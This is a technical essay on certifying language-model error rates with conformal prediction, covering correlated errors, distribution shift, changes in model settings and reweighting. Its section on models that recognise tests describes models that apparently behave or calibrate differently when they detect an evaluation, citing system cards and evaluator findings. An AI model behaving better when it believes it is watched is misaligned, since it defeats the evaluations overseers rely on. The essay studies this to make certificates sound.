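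Without the imaginary group, the group-level Bayesian bootstrap is valid only in large samples, but it gets the spread roughly right. Suppose a model gives wrong answers to all 20 wordings of each of two questions, making 40 errors in 1,000 answers. Weighting answers individually gives a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points for the error rate. Weighting them by group gives 2.7 points, because all the answers to a question gain or lose weight together.

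Clustered standard errors likewise depend on having many groups. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) extends them to other performance measures, such as the F₁ score, and allows any form of dependence within a group. Its proof requires independent groups of limited size and excludes cases where the true rate is exactly 0% or 100%. In practice, an error-free sample is also a problem because every deviation is zero, which makes the standard error zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against normal approximations for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points, and 50 groups are well below that.

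Clustered standard errors apply to the average over all questions, so larger groups count for more. Bounds computed from one question per group or from group averages weight each group equally. If long documents have more questions and the model does worse on them, the error rate averaged over documents is lower than the error rate over questions. The examiner has to decide which error rate the certificate covers before choosing the weights.

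### Conformal prediction for a new group

Conformal prediction can use all the questions in a group without assuming that they are independent. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) proposes several ways to do this. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) develops hierarchical conformal prediction, which explains and improves on some of them.

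The method assumes hierarchical exchangeability, meaning that groups are exchangeable with one another and questions are exchangeable within each group. Each of the K calibration groups gets a total weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among its scores. The remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to an infinite score that stands in for the new group. The threshold is the smallest score at which the cumulative weight reaches 1 − α.

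The proof is like the one for split conformal prediction. If the new group's scores were known and had the same total weight as any other group's, the new question would be equivalent to a random question from a random group. Its score would then fall at or below the weighted threshold with probability at least 1 − α. Replacing the unknown scores with infinity can only raise the threshold, so the bound still holds.

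For 50 groups of 20 questions, each score has a weight of 1/1,020. The threshold for 90% coverage is the 918th smallest score, compared with the 901st for 1,000 independent questions. For 95% coverage, it is the 969th instead of the 951st. At 99%, the threshold is infinite because the total weight of the 50 groups is 50/51, or about 98%. A finite threshold requires at least 1/α − 1 groups, the same as the minimum number of examples in the ordinary method.

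Lee and colleagues compared their method with three from Dunn and colleagues in 500 simulated trials, with a target of 80% coverage. They used either 10 calibration groups of two observations or 50 groups of five.

| Method | Coverage, 10 groups | Width, 10 groups | Coverage, 50 groups | Width, 50 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical conformal prediction | 85.5% | 5.42 | 81.3% | 3.84 |
| Pooling the groups' score distributions | 76.6% | 4.36 | 79.5% | 3.69 |
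| Double conformal | 89.4% | 5.75 | 96.3% | 6.34 |
| One observation per group | 81.8% | 4.82 | 80.5% | 3.85 |

Pooling leaves out the infinite score, so its coverage falls short when there are few groups. Double conformal computes a threshold within each group and then a threshold across groups, allowing half the miss rate at each step, which makes its intervals much too wide. Using one randomly chosen observation per group gives valid intervals, which were about as wide as the hierarchical method's with 50 groups. But its coverage varied more between trials, with a standard deviation of about 5.6 percentage points compared with 3.1. Dunn and colleagues' fourth method repeats the random choice many times and combines the results, and Lee and colleagues proved that this approximates their own method.

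The hierarchical guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over groups as well as questions. If answers in a group succeed or fail together, intervals with 90% coverage can contain the truth for every question about nine of ten passages and for no question about the tenth.

A few checked answers from the new group can help with this. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where an analyst has already seen some of the new group's outcomes. The method uses about half of these outcomes to adjust the predictions to that group and the rest for calibration. Because the number of outcomes seen from the new group is arbitrary, the groups are no longer exchangeable. The method restores exchangeability by choosing a calibration group at random, giving the new group the same size, and removing the chosen group from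 the calibration set. The coverage guarantee is still marginal, and it requires that a group's size be unrelated to the distribution of its answers.

### When nobody knows the groups

All of these corrections require knowing which questions to group together. Datasets usually record the passage or template behind each question, but not which questions depend on the same fact that the model lacks. If the model confuses one drug with another, for example, it may wrongly answer questions about the drug's dosage, side effects and use in pregnancy, even if those questions come from different sources and share few words.

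A thousand correct answers look the same whether they are all independent or come from 50 independent questions, with the answers to each question all right or all wrong together. The upper bound on the error rate is 0.30% in the first case and 5.8% in the second. A procedure that uses only the error count must return the same bound for both cases, and only the higher bound is valid for both.

*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) tries to infer the groups from embeddings, numerical representations of each prompt's meaning, without fixing the number of groups in advance. Grouping prompts this way can help reveal duplicates and near-duplicates. The paper found that standard analyses overstate the number of independent prompts. But similar meaning is only a proxy for correlated errors, so a certificate that relies on inferred groups has to list the inference among its assumptions.

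Broader groups are safer. If paragraphs in the same article may be related, the examiner can treat each article, rather than each paragraph, as one group. The bound is then valid as long as the articles are independent, however the questions within each one are related, but it can be much looser. The 11,873 reading questions in Noonan's example come from 1,204 paragraphs in only 35 articles. With no errors, the bound would be 0.25% if paragraphs were independent and 8.2% if only articles were. If every question might depend on one shared fact, there is only one group and no useful bound.

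It is much easier to avoid correlated errors when building the calibration set than to correct for them afterward. A thousand questions from a thousand unrelated sources take more work to write than 20 wordings of 50 questions, but they support a far tighter bound and require fewer assumptions about hidden groups.

### Many errors at the same time

Correlation in deployment is a separate problem, and it remains even if the calibration set consists of perfectly independent questions. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 1% and people use it 1,000 times in a day. The expected number of errors is 10. Its standard deviation is

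√( n p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] ),

which is the design effect again, with the whole day as one group. If errors are independent, this is about 3, so a day with more than 20 errors is very rare. If the pairwise correlation is 0.1, it is about 32.

With this correlation, a model could make no errors on ten days out of eleven and about 109 errors on the eleventh. Something like this could happen if tax law changed and the model kept applying the old rule to everyone who asked. Users who each check one answer would see the same 1% error rate as before. An organisation that has to correct all the errors, or that relies on most of the answers being right on any given day, faces a very different risk.

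A bound on the average error rate gives almost no information about whether errors occur together. If the average is 1% and the model gives 1,000 answers a day, we can conclude only, without further assumptions, that at most 10% of days have 100 or more wrong answers and at most 1% of days have all 1,000 wrong. If errors were independent, the probability of getting all 1,000 wrong in a day would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰.

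To certify a limit on bad days, the examiner has to count days. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of days have 100 or more errors takes 299 independent days, all with fewer than 100 errors. Consecutive days may not be independent, since an outdated rule can cause errors for weeks, so 299 consecutive days may be too few.

Accepting an answer only when a second model also gives it protects users less if the two models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

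Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. The models in the study are no longer current, but the trend with accuracy gives no reason to expect newer ones to be more independent.

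These figures describe which wrong answers the models choose, not how often they are wrong together. Both affect the value of a second opinion. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of four-option questions. If their errors are independent and their wrong answers are random, they give the same wrong answer on 0.33% of questions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 and they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, that share rises tenfold to 3.3%.

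Shared errors can also make the calibration set inaccurate if the examiner uses one model to mark another's answers. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and compared its marks with the true answers. The judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have made the same mistake. This makes the error count and any bound computed from it too low, however many independent questions the calibration set contains. Kim and colleagues advise checking the marks against true answers for each combination of judge and model.

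## How deployment comes to differ from the calibration set

A correctly computed certificate can still fail in deployment because something may have changed since the test. This could be the questions, the correct answers, the model's settings, the text around each question, or the rule for deciding which answers to act on. A small change can lower coverage only a little, but the size of the change is usually unknown. In one experiment, changing only a model's settings lowered average coverage from 90% to 64%, and to 51% in the worst cases.

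### Five ways for exchangeability to fail

The conformal guarantee requires that the new example's score be equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. That score depends on the question, the correct answer, the model, and anything else in the model's input. If any of these changes between calibration and deployment, high scores may become more common. The same can happen if people use only some of the answers.

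| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The questions | The examiner tests school science, but users ask about drug interactions |
| The correct answers | A new tax law makes the old answer wrong |
| The model's configuration | The company compresses the model after the test to save memory |
| The context | The test presents each question alone, but users ask it late in a long conversation |
| The selection of answers | The system acts only on answers that the model gives with high confidence |

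Covariate shift occurs when the questions change but the correct answer to any given question does not. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, measured its effect by computing conformal thresholds on one MMLU subject and testing them on another. They tested 16 open models on all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects, with a target coverage of 90%. Every model had pairs with coverage well below 90%. For several models, the median coverage was also below the target, but that alone could be chance, since nearly half of all calibration sets give slightly low coverage even without a shift. Shen's confidence thresholds failed similarly when moved from science questions to questions about popular misconceptions. Analysts can sometimes correct for covariate shift by giving more weight to the calibration questions that are most typical of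 deployment.

A change in the correct answers is harder to notice because the questions look the same. After an election, for example, people still ask who the prime minister is, and the model may give the old name with the same stated confidence as before. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) simulated this kind of change with 2,000 observations. The inputs had the same distribution throughout, but the formula linking them to the outcome changed twice. Conformal intervals with a 90% target covered 83.5% of the outcomes on average, and coverage dropped steeply after each change.

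They found a similar loss of coverage in real data on electricity transfers between two Australian states. Coverage was 85.2% over 3,444 time points, again with a 90% target. Shuffling the same records into random order, which makes them exchangeable, raised coverage to 89.9%, so the shortfall came from changes over time.

### How much coverage a shift can cost

Barber and colleagues proved a limit on the loss that depends on the total variation distance between two distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never produce the same outcome.

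Let S be the list of all n + 1 scores, including the new one, and let Sⁱ be the same list with the new example and calibration example i swapped. Give each calibration example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen before seeing the data. Then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σᵢ wᵢ d(S, Sⁱ) / (1 + Σᵢ wᵢ),

where d is the total variation distance. Ordinary conformal prediction sets every weight to 1, so the possible loss is roughly the average of the n distances.

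The bound depends on how much each swap changes the distribution of the scores. If the examples are exchangeable, a swap leaves that distribution unchanged, so every distance is zero and the usual guarantee holds. Otherwise, a swap can change the probability of a miss by at most the corresponding distance. An analyst can reduce the possible loss of coverage by giving low weights to examples that probably differ from deployment, such as old ones. But low weights leave less data for setting the threshold, so the intervals tend to widen, and if every weight is zero they are infinite.

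Suppose an examiner has 100 independent calibration examples and a 90% target. In deployment, 95% of the questions come from the same distribution as before, and 5% are of a kind that the calibration set could never contain. The distance between a calibration example and a new one is then 0.05. For independent examples, Barber and colleagues show that the distance caused by a swap is at most 2 × 0.05 − 0.05² = 0.0975. The loss is therefore at most

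100 × 0.0975 / 101 = 0.097,

and coverage is at least 80.3%.

This bound is pessimistic when all the calibration examples come from one distribution. The shift then affects only the new example, so it changes the probability of a miss by at most 0.05, and coverage is at least 85%. The theorem's bound is looser because it also allows every calibration example to have a different distribution and to depend on the others.

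That generality is useful when data change slightly throughout. Barber and colleagues describe a sequence of yes-or-no outcomes in which the probability of "yes" alternates between slightly above and slightly below one half. If the two probabilities are 51% and 49%, the bound guarantees at least 86% coverage for a 90% target. Yet a long enough sequence would almost certainly show the alternating pattern, so the data as a whole are far from exchangeable.

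The possible loss adds to the allowed miss rate, so it matters most when that rate is small. A distance of 0.05 could raise a 10% miss rate to 15% and a 1% miss rate to 6%. The loss also adds to a bound on an error rate. For the model with 50 errors in 1,000 answers, the same distance would raise the Clopper-Pearson bound from 6.3% to 11.3%.

The damage can be greater for a single stated percentage. Suppose the model marks its answers "99% sure" on a tenth of the familiar questions and all of the new ones. The new questions are 5% of the total, but they make up about a third of the answers marked "99% sure". If the model gets them all wrong, at most 66% of those marked answers are right.

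### Estimating the size of a shift

To use the bound in a certificate, the examiner needs a value for the distance. Lin and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate it without correct answers from deployment, because the scores depend on those answers. An examiner with enough of those answers could compute a new certificate directly. Otherwise, the examiner has to assume a value for the distance.

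Coverage depends only on how often scores fall below the threshold, so an examiner can use a smaller distance than total variation. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest difference between two distributions in the share of scores below any given value. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics with Applications to Bootstrap* (2026) derives coverage bounds from this distance. In one of its examples, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov bound can guarantee 90% coverage, but the total-variation bound cannot for any choice of α. The examiner still needs correct answers from deployment.

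Software that monitors the inputs can detect a shift without those answers, but it may not show how much coverage has fallen. Lee studied this in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), using eight classification tasks from a supply-chain database. Lee calibrated classifiers for tabular data, not language models, on records from February to July 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and tested them on later records.

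All eight tasks covered the same period, but the loss of coverage ranged from 0.1 to 77.1 percentage points. Standard shift detectors found a change in every task, but the strength of their signal was almost unrelated to the loss of coverage. Shifts in the scores themselves were more informative, with Kolmogorov-Smirnov distances of 0.68 to 0.96 in the tasks with catastrophic losses.

### The same model with different settings

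Coverage can also fall when the questions, correct answers and trained model stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, studied two settings that companies often change after testing, quantization and temperature. Quantization stores the model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Temperature divides the model's raw scores for possible next words before the software converts them to probabilities, so a low temperature makes the probabilities more extreme and a high one makes them more even.

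The study covered eight open models with up to about 7 billion parameters, from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemma, Llama, Phi and Mistral families. It combined three levels of quantization (16, 8 and 4 bits) with four temperatures (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2), for twelve configurations. The four benchmarks were CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), DBpedia-14 (text classification), MMLU-Pro (an exam) and MobileActions (phone commands). The nonconformity score was one minus the probability of the correct answer, and the target was 90%.

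In the main experiment, the deployed model always used 4 bits and a temperature of 0.5. Doula and Mühlhäuser computed a threshold under each of the twelve configurations and measured its coverage for the deployed model. The table gives averages over the eight models. "Worst" is each model's lowest coverage with a threshold from any of the eleven other configurations.

| Benchmark | Threshold from the deployed configuration | Other configurations, average | Other configurations, worst | Largest threshold |
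|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% | 91.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% | 91.5% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% | 92.2% |
| MobileActions | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% | 91.3% |

Chance cannot explain the MMLU-Pro result. The calibration sets had 2,500 questions, so without a shift the standard deviation of realised coverage would be only about 0.6 percentage points.

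Changing the temperature after calibration can remove the correct answer from the prediction set, even if the model still ranks the options in the same order. Suppose a model's raw scores for three options are 2, 1 and 0, and the second option is correct. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities are 51%, 31% and 19%. At 0.5, they are 87%, 12% and 2%. If the examiner calibrated at a temperature of 2 and the resulting rule keeps every option with a probability of at least 15%, the set includes the correct answer at a temperature of 2 but not at 0.5.

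The direction of the error is hard to predict. In the main experiment, thresholds from other configurations gave Qwen2.5-7B an average coverage of 94.6% on DBpedia-14, above the target. But when Doula and Mühlhäuser averaged over all four deployment temperatures, still with 4 bits, coverage was 56.7% on average and 22.0% with the worst thresholds.

The paper concludes that changing either temperature or quantization alone is enough to cause a loss. Its averages don't establish this, because most of the mismatched configurations differ from the deployed one in temperature, and many differ in both settings. Averaging over the deployed model's quantization level barely changed the MMLU-Pro results, which suggests temperature mattered more there.

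### Taking the largest threshold

If the company knows which configuration it will deploy, the examiner can calibrate with that one. If the configuration may vary among a known list, Doula and Mühlhäuser propose computing a threshold for each and using the largest. The largest threshold is at least as high as the one computed for whichever configuration is running, so the prediction set contains every answer that configuration's own threshold would keep. Coverage is therefore at least 90% under each configuration on the list. The examiner can reuse the same labelled questions for every configuration, because only the model's outputs need recomputing.

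A single threshold computed from the pooled examples of all twelve configurations does not give this protection. It is valid on average if deployment uses the same mix of configurations, but it can fail for any one of them. In the main experiment, it covered only 68.6% of the correct answers on MMLU-Pro.

How much the largest threshold enlarges the answer sets depends on the configuration in use. In the main experiment, the average set on MMLU-Pro grew only from 7.1 to 7.5 answers, because the deployed configuration already needed one of the highest thresholds. Averaged over the four deployment temperatures, the sets contained 8.6 to 9.3 answers, depending on the model, compared with 6.2 to 7.8 when the threshold matched the configuration. The questions have at most ten options, so these larger sets exclude almost none of them.

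Doula and Mühlhäuser also tested a method that estimates the configuration from the model's output and uses the largest threshold among the plausible configurations. It usually produced even larger sets, because it reserves half of the allowed miss rate for errors in that estimate. Neither method protects against a configuration that is not on the list.

These results concern the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, which temperature changes directly. Temperature may have a smaller or different effect on a percentage the model states in words. But changing the settings can still affect both the answer and the stated percentage, so a certificate for stated confidence should specify the configuration it covers.

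### Other context and selective use

Earlier messages, retrieved documents or other models' answers can change how a model responds to a question. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, found that coverage fell from 90% to about 74% when the prompt showed peers agreeing on a wrong answer. A check for unusual questions would not have detected this, because the questions were the same. The coverage guarantee holds only if the calibration questions have the same mix of surrounding text as the questions in deployment.

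Selection can break the guarantee without any change in the model or its inputs. Suppose prediction sets for multiple-choice questions have 90% coverage, and a company lets its system act whenever the set contains exactly one answer. This happens for 60% of the questions. If the other sets contain the correct answer 99% of the time, the single answers are right only 84% of the time, since

0.6 × 84% + 0.4 × 99% = 90%.

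The 90% figure is correct for all the questions together, but the company relies on the answers to 60% of them, and coverage is lower for that group. To certify those answers, the examiner can compute the Clopper-Pearson bound from fresh labelled examples that the system would have acted on.

Selection can also affect which examples enter the calibration set. Barber and colleagues illustrate this with the 2020 US presidential election. On election night, a forecaster can use only the counties that have already reported, and these are not a random sample. To imitate this, they used the 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the change in the Democratic vote in 1,957 other counties. Conformal intervals with a 90% target covered 74.3% of the outcomes. An examiner who includes only questions with easily checked answers risks the same problem, because the model may do worse on the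 rest.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may respond differently to questions that look like part of an evaluation. If its accuracy or stated confidence changes as a result, a calibration set of test-like questions is not exchangeable with deployment. Sampling topics at random from real use does not fix this if the model can still distinguish the test from ordinary use.

Suppose a model always states 95% confidence, but is right on 95% of the questions it treats as tests and 85% of the rest. If it treats 60% of the calibration questions as tests, its expected accuracy on the calibration set is 91%. With 90 errors in 1,000 answers, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on its error rate is 10.6%. But if it almost never treats questions as tests in deployment, its error rate there is close to 15%. A larger calibration set would only bring the bound closer to the calibration error rate of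 9%, and so further below the deployment error rate.

Developers have evidence that their models recognise some tests. Anthropic's evaluators found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025). Anthropic took this as an urgent sign that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic.

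OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings and should be considered alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. The AI publication Transformer reported that Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests of Astra were therefore not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

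Counting how often a model mentions being tested is an imperfect way to measure how often it recognises a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports about 30% more of these remarks than for Claude Opus 4.6, according to the online summary *Evaluation Awareness*. Anthropic attributes the increase mainly to more frequent refusals and a change in how the model words them, not to a large change in how it reasons about tests. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic has looked for signs of this unspoken recognition in the model's internal activations and studied what happens when researchers suppress them, as Yalvaçer describes in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*.

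A model could recognise every test question and still answer exactly as it would for a user, so recognising a test does not by itself show that stated confidence changes. The findings above concern remarks about testing and the value of safety tests, not whether a model's percentages match its accuracy.

To check whether a model's calibration changes when it recognises a test, an examiner can ask comparable questions in two formats, one like an exam and one like an ordinary request, and compare accuracy at each stated percentage. A difference would show that the format matters, but finding none would not rule out other cues. A safer approach is to build the calibration set from a random sample of answers the model has already given to real users, and to find the correct answers afterwards. The model had no test to recognise when it gave those answers, though the certificate still relies on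 future use resembling past use.

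## Reweighting the calibration set to match deployment

If only the mix of questions changes, an examiner can often restore a guarantee by giving more weight to the kinds of calibration questions that are more common in deployment. This requires knowing how much more or less common each kind has become, and it usually reduces the effective sample size. Reweighting can't correct for a change in which answers are right, and detecting such a change requires labelled examples from deployment.

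### Weighting by the likelihood ratio

Suppose a calibration set contains 1,000 answers that a model marked "95% sure", 900 to science questions and 100 to medical ones. The model got 18 of the science questions wrong (2%) and 12 of the medical ones (12%). Its overall error rate is 3%, with a Clopper-Pearson bound of about 4%, so the examiner certifies that such answers are right at least 95% of the time. But in deployment, 55% of the answers marked "95% sure" are to medical questions. If the model is as accurate as before within each subject, its error rate is now

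0.45 × 2% + 0.55 × 12% = 7.5%,

and the certificate is wrong.

The likelihood ratio w(x) is the probability of an input x in deployment divided by its probability in the distribution the calibration set was drawn from. It is 0.45/0.9 = 0.5 for the science questions and 0.55/0.1 = 5.5 for the medical ones. Weighting each answer by its ratio gives 18 × 0.5 + 12 × 5.5 = 75 weighted errors out of a total weight of 1,000, which is the correct error rate of 7.5%.

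Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, applied this idea to conformal prediction. Each calibration score gets a weight of

w(Xᵢ) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)),

where x is the new input. The remaining weight, w(x) divided by the same total, goes to an infinite score that stands in for the new example. The threshold is the smallest score at which the cumulative weight reaches 1 − α. If the ratio is exactly right and only the inputs have changed, coverage is at least 1 − α.

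The proof modifies the rank argument. Given a list of all n + 1 examples that doesn't show which one is new, each is equally likely to be the new one under exchangeability. Under covariate shift, the probability is proportional to the ratio, so each medical question on the list is 11 times as likely to be the new one as each science question. The rest of the proof is the same as for hierarchical conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that a similar method handles label shift, in which the mix of correct answers changes instead.

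Deployment must not include inputs that could never have appeared in the calibration set, because their ratio would be infinite. Inputs that are very rare in calibration are also a problem. If a new question is of a kind 120 times as common in deployment as in calibration, the infinite score gets a weight of 120/1,120, or 10.7%. This exceeds the 10% that a 90% target leaves out, so the method has to keep every possible answer.

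The analyst usually has to estimate the ratio. Tibshirani and colleagues did this by training a classifier to tell deployment inputs from calibration inputs, which doesn't require the correct answers for the deployment inputs. With equal numbers of each, an input to which the classifier assigns an 80% probability of coming from deployment has an estimated ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, with a 90% coverage target and 5,000 random splits. To create a shift, they resampled the test data in favor of certain inputs. Ordinary conformal intervals covered 90.2% of the outcomes without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting by the true ratio raised coverage to 90.8%, and weighting by ratios estimated with classifiers raised it to 91.0%. The inputs had only five dimensions, and one of the two classifiers had exactly the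 right form for the shift. The other sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which made the ratio infinite, so the researchers capped its estimates.

### The loss of effective sample size

Coverage varied more between splits after weighting, because a few heavily weighted examples determined most of the result. A common approximation for the effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

For the 900 answers with weight 0.5 and the 100 with weight 5.5, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 900 × 0.25 + 100 × 30.25 = 3,250. The effective sample size, n_eff, is 1,000²/3,250, or about 308. Tibshirani and colleagues found that the extra variation in the wing-section data almost exactly matched what ordinary conformal prediction gave with n_eff examples.

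The formula uses only the weights, so it can understate the uncertainty in a particular error rate. In the example, 12 of the 30 errors are medical, and they account for 88% of the errors' total weight. With 308 equally weighted examples, the standard deviation of a 7.5% error rate would be 1.5 percentage points, but here it is about 1.8.

### Weighting the Bayesian bootstrap

Weighted conformal prediction has only a marginal guarantee. Lou and Luo aim to limit the risk for the calibration set actually drawn by adding likelihood ratios to Snell and Griffiths's version of the Bayesian bootstrap, which includes a worst-case outcome. As before, a larger λ makes the output more cautious, B is the largest possible loss, and α is the target for the expected loss.

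1. Find the ratio wᵢ for each calibration example, and the average ratio w̄ among deployment inputs.
2. Draw n + 1 independent numbers E₁, …, Eₙ₊₁ from an exponential distribution with mean 1.
3. Multiply the first n by their ratios and the last by w̄, then divide all the products by their total. This gives n + 1 random weights that sum to one.
4. For each setting λ, add up the calibration losses multiplied by their weights, plus B multiplied by the last weight.
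5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, and take the smallest λ for which the result is at most α in a fraction β of the draws, such as 95%.
6. If the smallest λ that brings the weighted average of the calibration losses down to α is more cautious, use that one instead.

In the earlier example, the four river errors were 10, 20, 30 and 60 kilometres, with a cap of 100. If rivers that are hard to estimate are more common in deployment, their ratios might be 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2, which makes the average ratio in deployment 1.375. Multiplying the first four exponential draws (0.5, 1.5, 0.2 and 1.8) by their ratios, and the cap's draw of 1.0 by the average ratio, gives 0.25, 0.75, 0.2, 3.6 and 1.375, which add up to 6.175. The weighted error is 377/6.175, or about 61 kilometres, compared with 49.8 without the ratios.

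For the 1,000 answers marked "95% sure", the 95% quantile of the weighted error rate is about 11.0%. This is above the true deployment rate of 7.5%, while the unweighted bound of 4% is below it.

### Why credibility and confidence come apart

The new weights do not follow a Dirichlet distribution unless all the ratios are equal. Lou and Luo show that, without the extra worst-case weight, their density at (v₁, …, vₙ) is

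Γ(n) (Π wᵢ)⁻¹ (Σ vⱼ/wⱼ)⁻ⁿ.

This density stays between two positive limits everywhere. A Dirichlet density falls to zero or rises to infinity at some edge of its range unless all its parameters are 1, in which case it is constant. The new density is constant only if the ratios are equal, so it is not Dirichlet when they differ. A Dirichlet distribution whose parameters add up to n_eff is a good approximation in some cases, but it can miss effects such as the extra variation from the medical errors. Sampling from the exact distribution takes no more work.

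Without the Dirichlet distribution, the weighted method lacks the link to frequencies that the unweighted method had through the gaps between the sorted losses. Under covariate shift, the corresponding gaps depend on the ratio and on how the losses relate to the inputs, so no single distribution describes them all. The proof of Gaffke's conjecture, which gave the unweighted bound its frequentist guarantee, doesn't cover the new weights either.

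The 95% in step 5 is therefore a Bayesian credibility under a posterior that treats the ratios as known. It needn't match how often the method succeeds over repeated calibration sets. Lou and Luo also extend Snell and Griffiths's claim that the bound holds for every prior, but the objection to the original claim applies here too.

Knowing the ratios is hard, but an examiner who does know them can still get a frequentist guarantee by multiplying each loss by its ratio and treating the product as a graded loss. The product's average over the calibration distribution equals the expected loss in deployment, and no product can exceed the largest ratio times B. The products are i.i.d., so the unweighted bound applies. For the 1,000 answers, with a maximum of 5.5, this gives a 95% upper bound of 11.6%, only slightly looser than the 11.0% from the posterior.

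### The deployment certificate term by term

Lou and Luo prove a separate bound for estimated ratios. With probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets,

deployment risk ≤ α + B (Δ_w Δ_s + η + Δ_shift).

The first term is a product. Δ_w is the average absolute difference between the estimated and true ratios over calibration inputs, and Δ_s is half the range of the expected loss across inputs, as a fraction of B. Suppose the examiner in the example misses the shift and uses a ratio of 1 everywhere. Then Δ_w is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.9. The error rate is 2% on one subject and 12% on the other, so for this fixed rule Δ_s is 5 percentage points. The product is 4.5 points, which equals the gap between the 3% error rate in calibration and the 7.5% in deployment. If the model were equally accurate in both subjects, the wrong ratios would not create a gap.

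The second term, η, allows for sampling error. It shrinks as the calibration set grows and increases when some examples have very high ratios. The formula is explicit but loose. With 1,000 examples, a largest ratio of 5.5 and δ = 0.05, η is greater than 1, so the bound exceeds the largest possible loss. Lou and Luo suggest a sharper inequality, but it lowers η only to about 0.7. Even if all the ratios were equal, the main formula would give an η of 0.17, turning a 10% target into a 27% bound.

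The last term, Δ_shift, is the change in expected loss caused by a change in how inputs relate to correct answers. Nobody can estimate it without labelled examples from deployment, and Lou and Luo say that only an audit with labels can check it. For example, if a new tax law makes the model's answers wrong while people keep asking the same questions, every ratio is still 1 and the effective sample size is at its maximum.

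Δ_w is also unknown in practice, because calculating it requires the true ratios. A very low effective sample size suggests that the ratios may be unreliable, but a classifier that misses the shift produces ratios near 1, which keep the effective sample size high. The certificate is therefore useful mainly for describing what can go wrong, because an examiner can't calculate its value from the available data. Its upper limit relies only on the safeguard in step 6, so it doesn't prove that the Bayesian choice in step 5 fails at most 5% of the time. Experiments support that claim instead.

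### Failure rates with and without weights

Lou and Luo counted how often each method chose a setting whose deployment risk exceeded the target, allowing a failure rate of 5%. They estimated the ratios with a classifier trained on separate data.

The first experiment, a simulation, used intervals for outcomes that were noisier for some inputs, and those inputs were more common in deployment. In the second, also a simulation, each example had four parts and the loss was the share of parts above λ. In the PovertyMap experiment, the model predicted wealth from satellite images in a country missing from the calibration set. The Fashion-MNIST experiment used pictures of clothing, and the researchers made the ones that confuse the model more common in deployment. The target risk was 40% in the second experiment and 10% in the others.

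| Experiment | Unweighted Bayesian method | Weighted conformal risk control | Lou and Luo's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated intervals, n = 200 | 92.3% | 42.8% | 5.0% |
| Simulated four-part losses, n = 10 | 28.2% | 13.2% | 0.0% |
| Simulated four-part losses, n = 250 | 100% | 43.7% | 7.9% |
| PovertyMap | 29.0% | 18.7% | 1.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 45.0% | 6.5% |

The unweighted method failed more often as the calibration set grew, so collecting more data from the wrong distribution can make a certificate less reliable. With 10 examples, the bound was so loose that it often covered the deployment risk by accident. A larger calibration set tightens the bound toward the risk in the calibration distribution, which is lower than the risk in deployment. By 100 examples, the method failed in essentially every trial.

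Weighted conformal risk control kept the average risk near or below the target, which is all it guarantees. It still failed for over 40% of calibration sets in three of the five rows.

Lou and Luo's own method came much closer to the permitted rate, but partly because it returned no result in hard cases. With 10 examples, it found no acceptable setting in 93% of trials, and the 0.0% covers only the other 7%. Under a stronger shift, it found none in any trial with up to 100 examples. On PovertyMap, only 747 of 2,600 data splits passed a check that the calibration and deployment inputs overlapped enough. Its intervals were also wider. In the first experiment they averaged 13.4 units, 26% wider than the narrowest interval that would have met the target.

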